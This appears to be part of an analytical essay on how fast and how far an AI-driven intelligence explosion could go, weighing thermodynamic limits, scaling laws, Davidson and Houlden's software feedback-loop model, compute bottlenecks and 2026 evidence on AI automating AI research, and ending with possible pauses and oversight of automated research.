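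That comparison depends on the uncertain figure of 10¹⁵, but estimates of the energy neurons use per signal support the same conclusion. Karbowski (2024), in *Information Thermodynamics*, estimates that sending one bit across a synapse takes roughly 100,000 kT, about five orders of magnitude above the limit. *Brain activity and cognition* cites a finding by Simon Laughlin and colleagues that blowflies use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit of visual information, more than ten million times the limit. The physicist Jess Riedel suggests in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) that nerves waste energy partly because they have many moving parts and need redundancy to work reliably.

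Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, claim almost the opposite, that the brain operates at only 1.26 times Landauer's limit. They simulated groups of neurons arranged on a sphere and concluded that a brain performs 6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, about 6,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate. Their efficiency figure depends on how accurately this model represents the way the brain stores and processes information, so the estimates for real neurons are better evidence.

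Landauer's limit applies only to erasing bits, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to undo every step, could in principle avoid most of that energy use. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (2025) calculates that some physical networks would have no minimum energy requirement for processing an input if they ran slowly enough, although writing each of the network's settings would take a few kT. For a network with a trillion settings, that is about a hundred-millionth of a joule. Practical machines of this type are a long way off. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, who works on reversible computing, estimates that the field had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for ordinary computing.

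### The dispute over the brain's efficiency

Cannell argues that practical computers can't come close to Landauer's limit, and that the brain is already within about one order of magnitude of the real limit for its size. He thinks a bit that uses only kT ln 2 of energy is useless, because the device will either get it wrong half the time or take forever, and he estimates that a reliable bit needs about 50 times as much. Brains and chips also consist mostly of wiring, which loses energy along its whole length. By his calculation, the brain's wiring would need up to about a watt even if every segment were as efficient as possible. Synapses also multiply signals of varying strength instead of switching between 0 and 1, and he thinks multiplying to 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 charged particles.

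If Cannell is right, most of the possible improvement in hardware will already have happened by the time the first AI system matches the brain's efficiency, which would make a rapid takeoff less likely. If the brain were instead six orders of magnitude from the limit, he says, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades at the current pace after AI matched the brain, and AI might make that progress much faster.

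*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that the laws of physics don't require this extra energy. A machine can recover most of the energy used to represent a bit when it erases it, so erasing even a very reliable bit needs to dissipate only kT ln 2. A digital circuit could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's estimate for an analogue synapse is about 6,000 electronvolts. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement either, since a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using energy.

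In the comments on that reply, Cannell says he meant only conventional computers, which constantly erase information, and accepts that he should say so more carefully. That settles most of the argument about physics in his critics' favour, but they still disagree about engineering. Cannell doubts that reversible computers or superconducting wires will be practical in the foreseeable future. His critics answer that he can't rule out inventions by a system more capable than any human engineer. They are right about the long run, but new kinds of computer take years to develop and manufacture, so Cannell's limit may still apply for the first few years after AI reaches human level.

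Another of his critics argues more simply that people can "just make more GPUs", the graphics chips that most AI runs on. Efficiency determines how much computing a watt can do, but it doesn't limit the number of watts. A brain's power is limited because it has to fit in a skull and run on food. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put the largest data center in operation, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, the power of about 47 million brains. In 20 seconds, Colossus 2 can use as much energy as a 30-year-old's brain has used in its lifetime, about 5 megawatt-hours.

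Chips are less efficient than brains, so this power could not run 47 million electronic brains. Cannell estimates that a 2021 graphics chip uses about 300 watts to do as much arithmetic as a brain. If all of Colossus 2's power went to such chips, they could do the arithmetic of about 3 million brains. Cannell argues that manufacturers can't quickly increase their output even tenfold. This limits how soon AI could use more hardware, but not how much it could eventually use.

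### Scaling laws and effective compute

Better software can do the same job as more chips. A new training method that achieves the same result with half the computing power helps a developer as much as doubling the number of chips. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so a developer with ten times as many chips and software that is five times as efficient has 50 times the effective compute.

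Scaling laws describe how much a model improves as it grows. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

to the results. L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of adjustable settings in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. They estimated E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, and a later reanalysis changed these values somewhat.

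Chinchilla, the largest model trained for this work, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the last two terms add up to 0.25, so the total error is 1.94. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much text, would take about 100 times as much computing power to train. The last two terms would fall to 0.12 and the total error to 1.81.

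The constant E is the irreducible error in predicting text, so it doesn't shrink as the model or its training text grows. For example, a writer may choose "big" or "large", and no amount of intelligence will reveal which. An E of 1.69 is about as much uncertainty as a choice between five or six equally likely tokens.

This floor limits how well anyone can predict text, but it doesn't limit ability in general. Predicting some text would take abilities that no person has. If a page gives a very large number and then lists its factors, a perfect predictor would have to work out the factors before reading them. Large gains in ability may also barely change the average error. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the answer to a hard problem, and the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 1% to almost 100%. Its average error falls by only 0.005. Developers also train models further to solve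 problems, such as those in mathematics, instead of predicting text, and E doesn't limit how well a model can do that.

### How far software could improve

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden make the most detailed estimate of the room left in software. They estimate that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI has taken over all AI research, meaning that a fixed amount of computing power could train a far more capable system. They don't think the computing power needed for existing abilities could fall without limit, since a basic calculator will never be able to run an AI that matches a human expert.

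Davidson and Houlden begin by comparing the efficiency of AI training with that of human learning. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, performs 10²⁴ in total. They assume that developers will use about 10²⁸ operations to train the first system that can do all AI research, which would make its training 10,000 times less efficient than a human's. Because both numbers are uncertain, they put the gap at two to six orders of magnitude rather than exactly four. Carlsmith's range for the brain, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, would be enough to produce that spread.

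They then list seven ways to improve on human learning.

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more training data | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10 times |
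| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between minds | 3 to 10 times |

AI could spend more of its training on relevant data than human experts, who give their subject at most eight hours a day on average. The data could also be better, because most people learn from material far worse than an outstanding teacher could prepare, and AI could eventually add examples of superhuman work. The brain has physical constraints too. Its signals are slow, and its synapses adjust using only nearby information, whereas a program can adjust a whole network at once. Evolution also searches blindly and doesn't always find the best design. In giraffes, for instance, one nerve runs down the neck and back up again to end close to where it started. Copies of an AI system could also coordinate by passing their internal states directly to one another, while people have to share ideas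 through language.

Multiplying the seven low figures gives about 7,000, or almost 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives almost 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 because 14 seems extremely high and some of the factors may overlap. That leaves 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond human learning. Adding the 2 to 6 needed to reach human learning gives a total of 6 to 16.

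The cut has some justification, because the seven high figures are unlikely to all be right. If the factors were independent, and each were equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the total would have about a 90% chance of falling between 6.5 and 11 orders of magnitude. But this supports the upper limit only if the individual ranges are sound.

The largest factor, more data, is also the easiest to question. Hoffmann and colleagues' results suggest that a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, counting one per second. Under their formula, a smaller network trained on more data could match the brain with about 30,000 times less computation. That would be roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, far fewer than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and GPT-2 was nowhere near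 human ability. The formula therefore can't apply to brains as it stands.

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that brains may scale quite differently from language models. Their argument depends only on the weaker assumption that a learner as efficient as the brain would benefit about as much from extra data as a language model does. They also point out that no animal lives long enough to learn for thousands of years. People probably would learn much more if they lived that long, but nobody knows how much more, and counting one piece of data per second is arbitrary.

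### Whether the estimate has any evidence behind it

One critic on LessWrong read the paper twice and found no evidence in it about where the limits lie. If better data could make learning 300 times as efficient, the critic asked, why not 3,000 or three million times? Known physical limits, such as Landauer's limit, barely constrain the answer. The critic also worried that the paper's length and formal model would make guesses look like findings.

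Davidson replied that he had interviewed people about possible improvements, asked them to guess their sizes, and had others review the results. He agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in the model, especially for fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm. But he maintained that the paper does contain evidence, including its estimate of the gap between AI and human learning and its reasoning for some of the other factors.

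The evidence is much better for the first 2 to 6 orders of magnitude than for the rest. Brains show that a physical system can learn that efficiently, though chips may be poorly suited to the same methods. No known system learns more efficiently than a brain, so the estimate of a further 4 to 10 orders of magnitude is mostly informed guesswork, and the true figure could be well above or below that range.

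Past progress in software is only a rough guide to how much room remains. Epoch AI found that training a model as good as GPT-2 became about 100 times more efficient in three years, and Davidson and Houlden don't know of a much larger gain over any period. But this measures how much less compute was needed to reach a fixed level of ability, while their estimate concerns how much more ability a fixed amount of compute could produce. When a reader pointed this out, Davidson agreed that it made the history a weaker argument against a high limit. The reader also noted that the cost of transistors fell by a factor of about 100 million between 1969 and 2005, so gains that large do happen in some technologies.

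Cannell expects much less room in software. He believes that the brain's way of learning is already reasonably efficient, and says this belief led him to predict that very large neural networks would succeed. One critic replies that his detailed evidence is about human vision, so it supports few conclusions about reasoning in general. Even if he correctly predicted that brain-like methods would work, other methods could still work much better.

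A shortage of data could stop progress well before algorithms reach their limits. Davidson and Houlden count data as part of software, and much recent progress has come from training on text already on the internet. Another reader doubted that any number of automated researchers could find more data. Davidson called this one of the model's biggest weaknesses. AI systems would have to produce most of the new data themselves, though he thought they could target the skills they lacked better than ordinary internet text does.

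### Better chips and more of them

Progress could continue even if software could not be improved any further. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives separate estimates for better chips and for more chips, and a slightly different one for software.

| Source of effective compute | Room, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | About 12 |
| Chip technology, within the current paradigm | About 2 |
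| Chip technology, approaching Landauer's limit | About 6 in total |
| Chip production, with energy captured on Earth | About 5 |
| Chip production, with all the Sun's energy | About 14 in total |

Improvements in software, chips near Landauer's limit and production on Earth together leave room for about 23 orders of magnitude of growth. Using the Sun's full output would raise that to 32, because the Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. Nobody could capture much of that energy within months, so it matters little for a rapid takeoff.

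Forethought's estimate for current chip technology is close to Cannell's, which puts graphics chips one or two orders of magnitude from their practical limit. They disagree about the further four orders of magnitude that would bring computers close to Landauer's limit. Even if Cannell is right about those four, Forethought's other estimates leave room for 19 orders of magnitude of improvement. The brain's energy efficiency is therefore a weak argument that AI must stop near the human level, though it is a better argument that hardware won't improve a millionfold soon after AI reaches that level.

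Most of the uncertainty is still in the software figure. The total also assumes that the gains multiply, which may not be fully true, because a method that works well on today's chips could work badly on very different chips or at a much larger scale.

### What more effective compute would buy

According to Forethought, effective compute for training has grown about tenfold a year, so 6 to 16 orders of magnitude equal 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. OpenAI went from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT in three years, and reached o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, roughly three years later. How quickly AI could use up the remaining room depends on how fast it can do research.

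Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for larger increases. He suggests that a millionfold increase in effective compute might provide 1,000 times as many copies of an AI system, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. A company that started with 30,000 AI researchers as good as top human experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, would then have 30 million, each thinking at 120 times human speed. In this example, the gap in ability between each AI researcher and the top human expert would be about three times the gap between that expert and a typical one.

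The effect of such a lead would vary widely by field. If the trend that Thompson and colleagues found in chess continued, a millionfold increase in computing power would add about 1,450 Elo points, almost the distance from a beginner to a grandmaster. The gains would have to shrink, though, as play approached perfection. If the trend in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political persuasion continued, the same increase would move people's opinions about 10 points further on a 100-point scale, roughly doubling the average effect. It would extend weather forecasts by only days if the traditional two-week limit is right.

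Davidson and Houlden assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI's overall capabilities by as much as it has in recent years. They think this could be too optimistic, because developers may have to use a lot of computing power to generate data, which they haven't needed to do in the past. It could also be too pessimistic, because researchers may find methods that benefit more from scale. Existing trends can't show whether the assumption will hold far above the level of human experts, since they mostly come from systems below or near that level.

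## How fast AI research done by AI could move

If Forethought's estimate is roughly right, software has enough room left for 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. AI systems that did the research might use up that room much faster, because each improvement would also provide more and better AI researchers. This is the software feedback loop, which works even without more hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips depend on factories that take years to build. The paper's 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI.

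Improvements also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The loop speeds up if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the work, and slows down otherwise.

### Why r = 1 divides acceleration from slowdown

The returns to software research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the work researchers have done so far, so 200 people add twice as much to it in a year as 100 people.

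Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If r = 1, cumulative research effort has to double for efficiency to double, so each doubling takes twice as much work as the last. But there are also twice as many researchers to do it, so each doubling takes the same time, and efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate.

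If r = 2, each doubling of software takes about 1.4 times as much work as the last, so twice as many researchers finish it in 71% of the time. If r = 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work, so twice as many researchers need twice as long. Progress therefore accelerates when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

An r of 2 can't last forever. If r stayed at 2 and the first doubling took a year, each later doubling would take 71% as long as the one before, and software would become infinitely efficient in about three and a half years.

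In practice, doubling the number of researchers overnight would not double the pace of research, because some of them would duplicate each other's work and all of them would share the same computers. Forethought's model allows for this with a second number, p, which is how many times the pace doubles when the number of researchers doubles. The time for each doubling of software is then

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

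The examples above assume p = 1. With p = 0.3 and r = 2, each doubling takes 90% as long as the last instead of 71%. A smaller p makes both acceleration and slowdown more gradual, but r = 1 still separates the two.

### The inputs to Davidson and Houlden's model

Davidson and Houlden begin their simulation when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. They hold computing power constant and draw four inputs at random from these ranges.

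| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is much smaller than 900 because the AI systems would have to share computers for their experiments. Five AI researchers surveyed gave estimates averaging a tenfold speed-up in software. Their estimates for the separate sources of the gain, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, came to a total of 28. A simple economic formula gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 to be cautious. They also point out that weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easiest improvements.

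Their estimate of r starts with programs that recognise images. Epoch AI found that the training efficiency of these programs doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden then make five adjustments:

- up to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable AI
- up to 4, to include improvements that developers make after the main training run
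- down to 3, because computing power for experiments would stop growing
- down to 1.7, because researchers would no longer get ever larger machines, each with its own easy improvements to find
- down to 1.2, because they expect returns to worsen before AI takes over all the research

Most of these adjustments are judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. For the first, small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying by 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use 2. Using 1.7 instead, with the rest of the calculation unchanged, would make r almost exactly 1. Davidson and Houlden's full range implies about a 60% chance that r starts above 1, as it must for the loop to accelerate.

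The median p of 0.3 comes from multiplying two guesses: a penalty of 0.6 for researchers working in parallel, and 0.5 for the share of software progress that comes from thinking rather than from computing power for experiments.

### The median case

In the model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after one sixth of the doublings (1 − 1/1.2 = 1/6), so the loop stops accelerating with five sixths of them still to come. If r starts at 3.6, it stays above 1 for the first 72% of the doublings.

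Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, or about 91 days. They define a doubling as any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. An eightfold speed-up shortens the first doubling to 11.4 days. A note in the paper counts each year of progress as four doublings, so the median distance to the limit, 11 years of progress, is 44 doublings. The formula then gives the following results.

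| Doublings completed | r | Days needed for the next doubling | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 10.2 | 44 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 9.8 | 83 |
| 16 | 0.76 | 12.2 | 167 |
| 22 | 0.60 | 21.3 | 257 |
| 26 | 0.49 | 41.2 | 365 |

Progress speeds up only slightly, from 8 times the recent pace to about 9.3 times, and begins to slow down within three months. But without the loop, if the company never expanded its first AI workforce, software would double about 11 times in the first year instead of 26. In the median case, the loop mainly delays the slowdown.

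Those 26 doublings would have taken six and a half years at the recent pace. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to more computing power, so they would count the doublings as a little over three years of AI progress.

The paper's conversion of four software doublings per year of AI progress is inconsistent with its other assumptions, which imply that ten years of progress equals 80 doublings. At four doublings per year, even a limit 16 years of progress away would be only 64 doublings away, so no simulation could make ten years of progress. Since some did, the simulations probably used a larger number. At eight doublings per year, the median distance to the limit is 88 doublings, r falls below 1 after 15 of them, and software doubles about 35 times in the first year, which is about 4.4 years of progress. The loop still starts to slow after a sixth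 of the distance, but it completes more doublings before then than it would at four per year.

Across all the random combinations, Davidson and Houlden found these chances of rapid progress:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

They advise readers to trust at most one significant figure, so their main results are about a 60% chance of three years of progress in one year and about a 20% chance of ten. In a version where AI takes over research gradually, the chance of ten years of progress rises to 32%, probably because that version starts with a higher r and more room to improve. They think AI progress could be 30 times faster for a year only if AI discovered a radically different way to make progress.

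Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, give a more dramatic example. They cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, they calculate, progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. This example differs from the median case mainly in assuming that r stays constant. That would be reasonable if the limit were very far away, but the distance to the limit is the least certain number in the calculation.

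Three years of progress in four months would be fast enough for a rapid takeoff if that much progress is enough to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson and Houlden expect it to produce AI that is significantly superhuman in many broad areas, which is close to superintelligence but may fall short of it. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, expects more. Davidson and Houlden roughly calculate about a 20% chance that the loop would move faster than the median forecast in *AI 2027*.

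### Whether intelligence can keep growing

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the claim that intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate. He thinks this claim is extraordinary and needs very strong evidence, and he gives reasons to expect growth to slow: good ideas become harder to find, one part of a process that resists improvement can hold back the rest, and physical resources run out. He also argues that large increases in computing power have produced much smaller increases in performance. In Thompson and colleagues' chess data, for instance, skill grew only at a steady pace while computing power grew exponentially.

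The best-known evidence that ideas become harder to find comes from computer chips. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that it took more than 18 times as many researchers to double the density of chips in 2014 as in 1971. But r depends on how much progress those researchers made. The number of researchers doubled about four times in those 43 years, while the density of chips doubled about 21 times, or roughly five times for each doubling of researchers. If chips could have done the research themselves, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were becoming much harder to find. The calculation of r therefore already includes Thorstad's first reason, which doesn't show that r is below 1.

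Thorstad's argument about performance is stronger. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes a related point about recent economic models, which usually measure how efficiently AI runs instead of how intelligent it is. He says they describe a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers keeps growing but their ability stays the same. Ord treats this as a lower limit on what could happen, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Even so, the models predict a different kind of growth from the one Thorstad doubts.

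But a rapid takeoff doesn't require intelligence to grow exponentially. Suppose each doubling of software adds the same small amount of ability. If AI needs 26 doublings to get from human level to superintelligence, it will still get there within a year in the median case. Thorstad's argument is good evidence against intelligence that multiplies without limit, but much weaker evidence about how soon AI could make a fixed number of improvements.

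### When experiments run short of computing power

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and a company can't run more experiments just because it has more researchers. Economists often describe this kind of problem with a constant-elasticity formula. Giving computing power and labour equal weight, it is

Y = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is the pace of research, C is computing power for experiments and L is research labour, all measured relative to today. The number ρ describes how well one can replace the other, and a lower ρ means that they are worse substitutes.

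If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as the number of researchers grows. With C still at 1, the pace can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2 this is 2⁵, so progress could be at most 32 times as fast, however many researchers there were. The maximum would be 4 times for ρ = −0.5 and more than 1,000 times for ρ = −0.1. Davidson and Houlden assume that ρ is zero, in which case there is no maximum.

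A bottleneck of this kind would slow the later stages of the loop more than its start. With ρ = −0.2, the first 900-fold increase in labour makes research about ten times as fast, slightly more than the median speed-up in Davidson and Houlden's model. However much labour grew after that, research could become only about three times faster still. Once most of that gain had been achieved, progress would slow as if the AI workforce had stopped growing.

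The formula also weakens an argument for a large initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden ask readers to imagine an AI company with 30 times fewer researchers who each think 30 times more slowly. They suggest that if its progress would be far slower, the opposite change might make progress far faster. But with ρ = −0.2, cutting labour 900-fold makes research 88 times slower, while increasing it 900-fold makes research only ten times faster.

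The AI researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that a software explosion could produce more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden expect at least several. Much of this disagreement is about ρ, which is very hard to measure.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can substitute for computing power in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two reasonable versions of the formula gave opposite answers. Labour seemed a good substitute when they counted all computing power for experiments, but it could hardly replace computing power when they measured that power against the size of the largest models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive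 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

Which of the two versions applies depends on whether small experiments are good enough. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow along with the largest models. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might find better ways to do so.

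Davidson and Houlden reply that companies have never been able to run more and more of the largest experiments, because their best models have grown along with their computing power, yet software has improved anyway. They add that improvements made after the main training run depend less on large experiments. This is a good reply to the claim that progress requires a growing number of huge experiments, but weaker evidence about what would happen if 900 times as much labour were limited to the same number of experiments, because no company has been in that position.

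Researchers' guesses suggest that computing power matters less than the formula implies. In interviews for *AI 2027*, they estimated that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power, while the formula gives a 72% slowdown with ρ = −0.2 and equal weights. But they were guessing about a situation in which each researcher would still have plenty of computing power.

### How long each cycle takes

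The economic models treat improvement as continuous, but a company has to finish building a better AI system before that system can help with research. Ord calls the time for one complete cycle the generation time. He proves that if this time can't fall below some minimum, progress can't reach infinity in a finite time, however large the improvement in each cycle.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in which each round of progress takes less time than the last. Suppose AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. At that rate, they would finish infinitely many doublings in four years. If no doubling could take less than three months, the pace would level off at four a year.

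Ord's proof rules out infinite progress but still allows a rapid takeoff. If the number of AI researchers started at ten and was squared every three months, it would reach 100 million after nine months. Growth like this is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, and Ord considers it the normal case for a feedback loop whose cycles take time.

Training runs, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more, are probably the main obstacle to shorter cycles. Developers could avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of training a new one from scratch. They could also use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their model in this way, the results barely changed, but they assumed that training time could halve whenever the pace of progress doubled. Ord expects training time to reach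 a minimum eventually, but nobody has good evidence about what that minimum is.

### Measurements from 2026

AI now does much of the work at the companies that build it. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate this work, so independent ratings would be more convincing.

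Even an accurate estimate of the share of research work done by AI would be a poor guide to how fast research moves. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest as slowly as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90%, research would be ten times as fast, limited by the 10% that people still did. Automation could therefore increase for a long time with little speedup, and then have a large effect as AI took over the last few tasks.

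Those last tasks may include deciding what to try. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared research decisions by its staff and by Claude, models from 2025 did better than the staff 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But choosing a good next step is easier than planning a research programme. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

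Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the strength of the loop directly. In their model, progress becomes self-sustaining, meaning that it accelerates without any more people or computing power, if

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI from better software) > 1

They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They set the first term at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third at 6.5, so the second has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means an AI system that scores one point higher has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

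The actual figure seems to be lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken more than a ninefold gain.

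This is the best available evidence that the loop was not yet self-sustaining in 2026, but small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. The 9% is an average, and AI's contribution may have been much larger recently than at the start. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the average over those points would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to below 8%.

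Other uncertainties make the loop look weaker. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. A twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, each unit of effort is producing less progress.

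The loop could also speed up only some kinds of progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be most useful where a program can quickly check the result, such as making existing code run faster. Some of these improvements are limited. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, for example, can become at most twice as efficient. AI might therefore cause a burst of progress that ends when only the harder problems are left. It might also become much better at programming and mathematics without improving as quickly at work that takes longer to check.

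Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has not yet made research productive enough to start an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. They cite some tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete research projects that take people months by mid-2028, and they take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years. They acknowledge that nobody has direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would hold AI back. Companies could settle several of these questions by publishing how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI.

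Forecasts vary widely. In a 2025 METR study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because a system could build its successor without tripling the growth rate of effective compute. The AI Futures Project seems to expect an intelligence explosion sooner, judging by the title of its November 2026 update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites.

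### Which limits slow a takeoff

Many limits on what AI can do have little effect on how fast it can improve its own software. An AI researcher doesn't need to know next month's weather or the winner of the next election to find a better training method. The irreducible error in forecasting would remain after a takeoff without delaying it. Landauer's limit doesn't matter at this stage either, because software can be improved without changing the chips that companies already have.

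Scarce computing power slows the loop because it limits how many AI researchers can run and how many experiments they can do. Companies will probably keep buying chips during a takeoff, which would make progress faster than in a model that holds hardware fixed. But they may not get as many as they want. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

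Slow real-world experiments limit some abilities more than others. Chan and colleagues suggest that progress in areas such as biology may have to rely on slower and more expensive feedback than software research does. This matters for takeoff because an AI system that was superhuman only at software research would not be a superintelligence. The software loop could make an AI system far better than any human programmer within months, but the same system might need years to become as good at work it could learn only by doing.

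People can also slow the loop deliberately. Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody stops to check whether a new system is safe or to work out how it differs from the last one. In their median case, with the limit 44 doublings away, the first 24 doublings take about ten months. If the company stopped for a 30-day review after every four doublings, those 24 would take about 15 months. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider limits on how fast capabilities may increase and prepare ways to pause automated research in particular data centres. Because a company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up or move ahead, Chan and colleagues also recommend developing ways to verify that everyone is keeping to an agreed pace.
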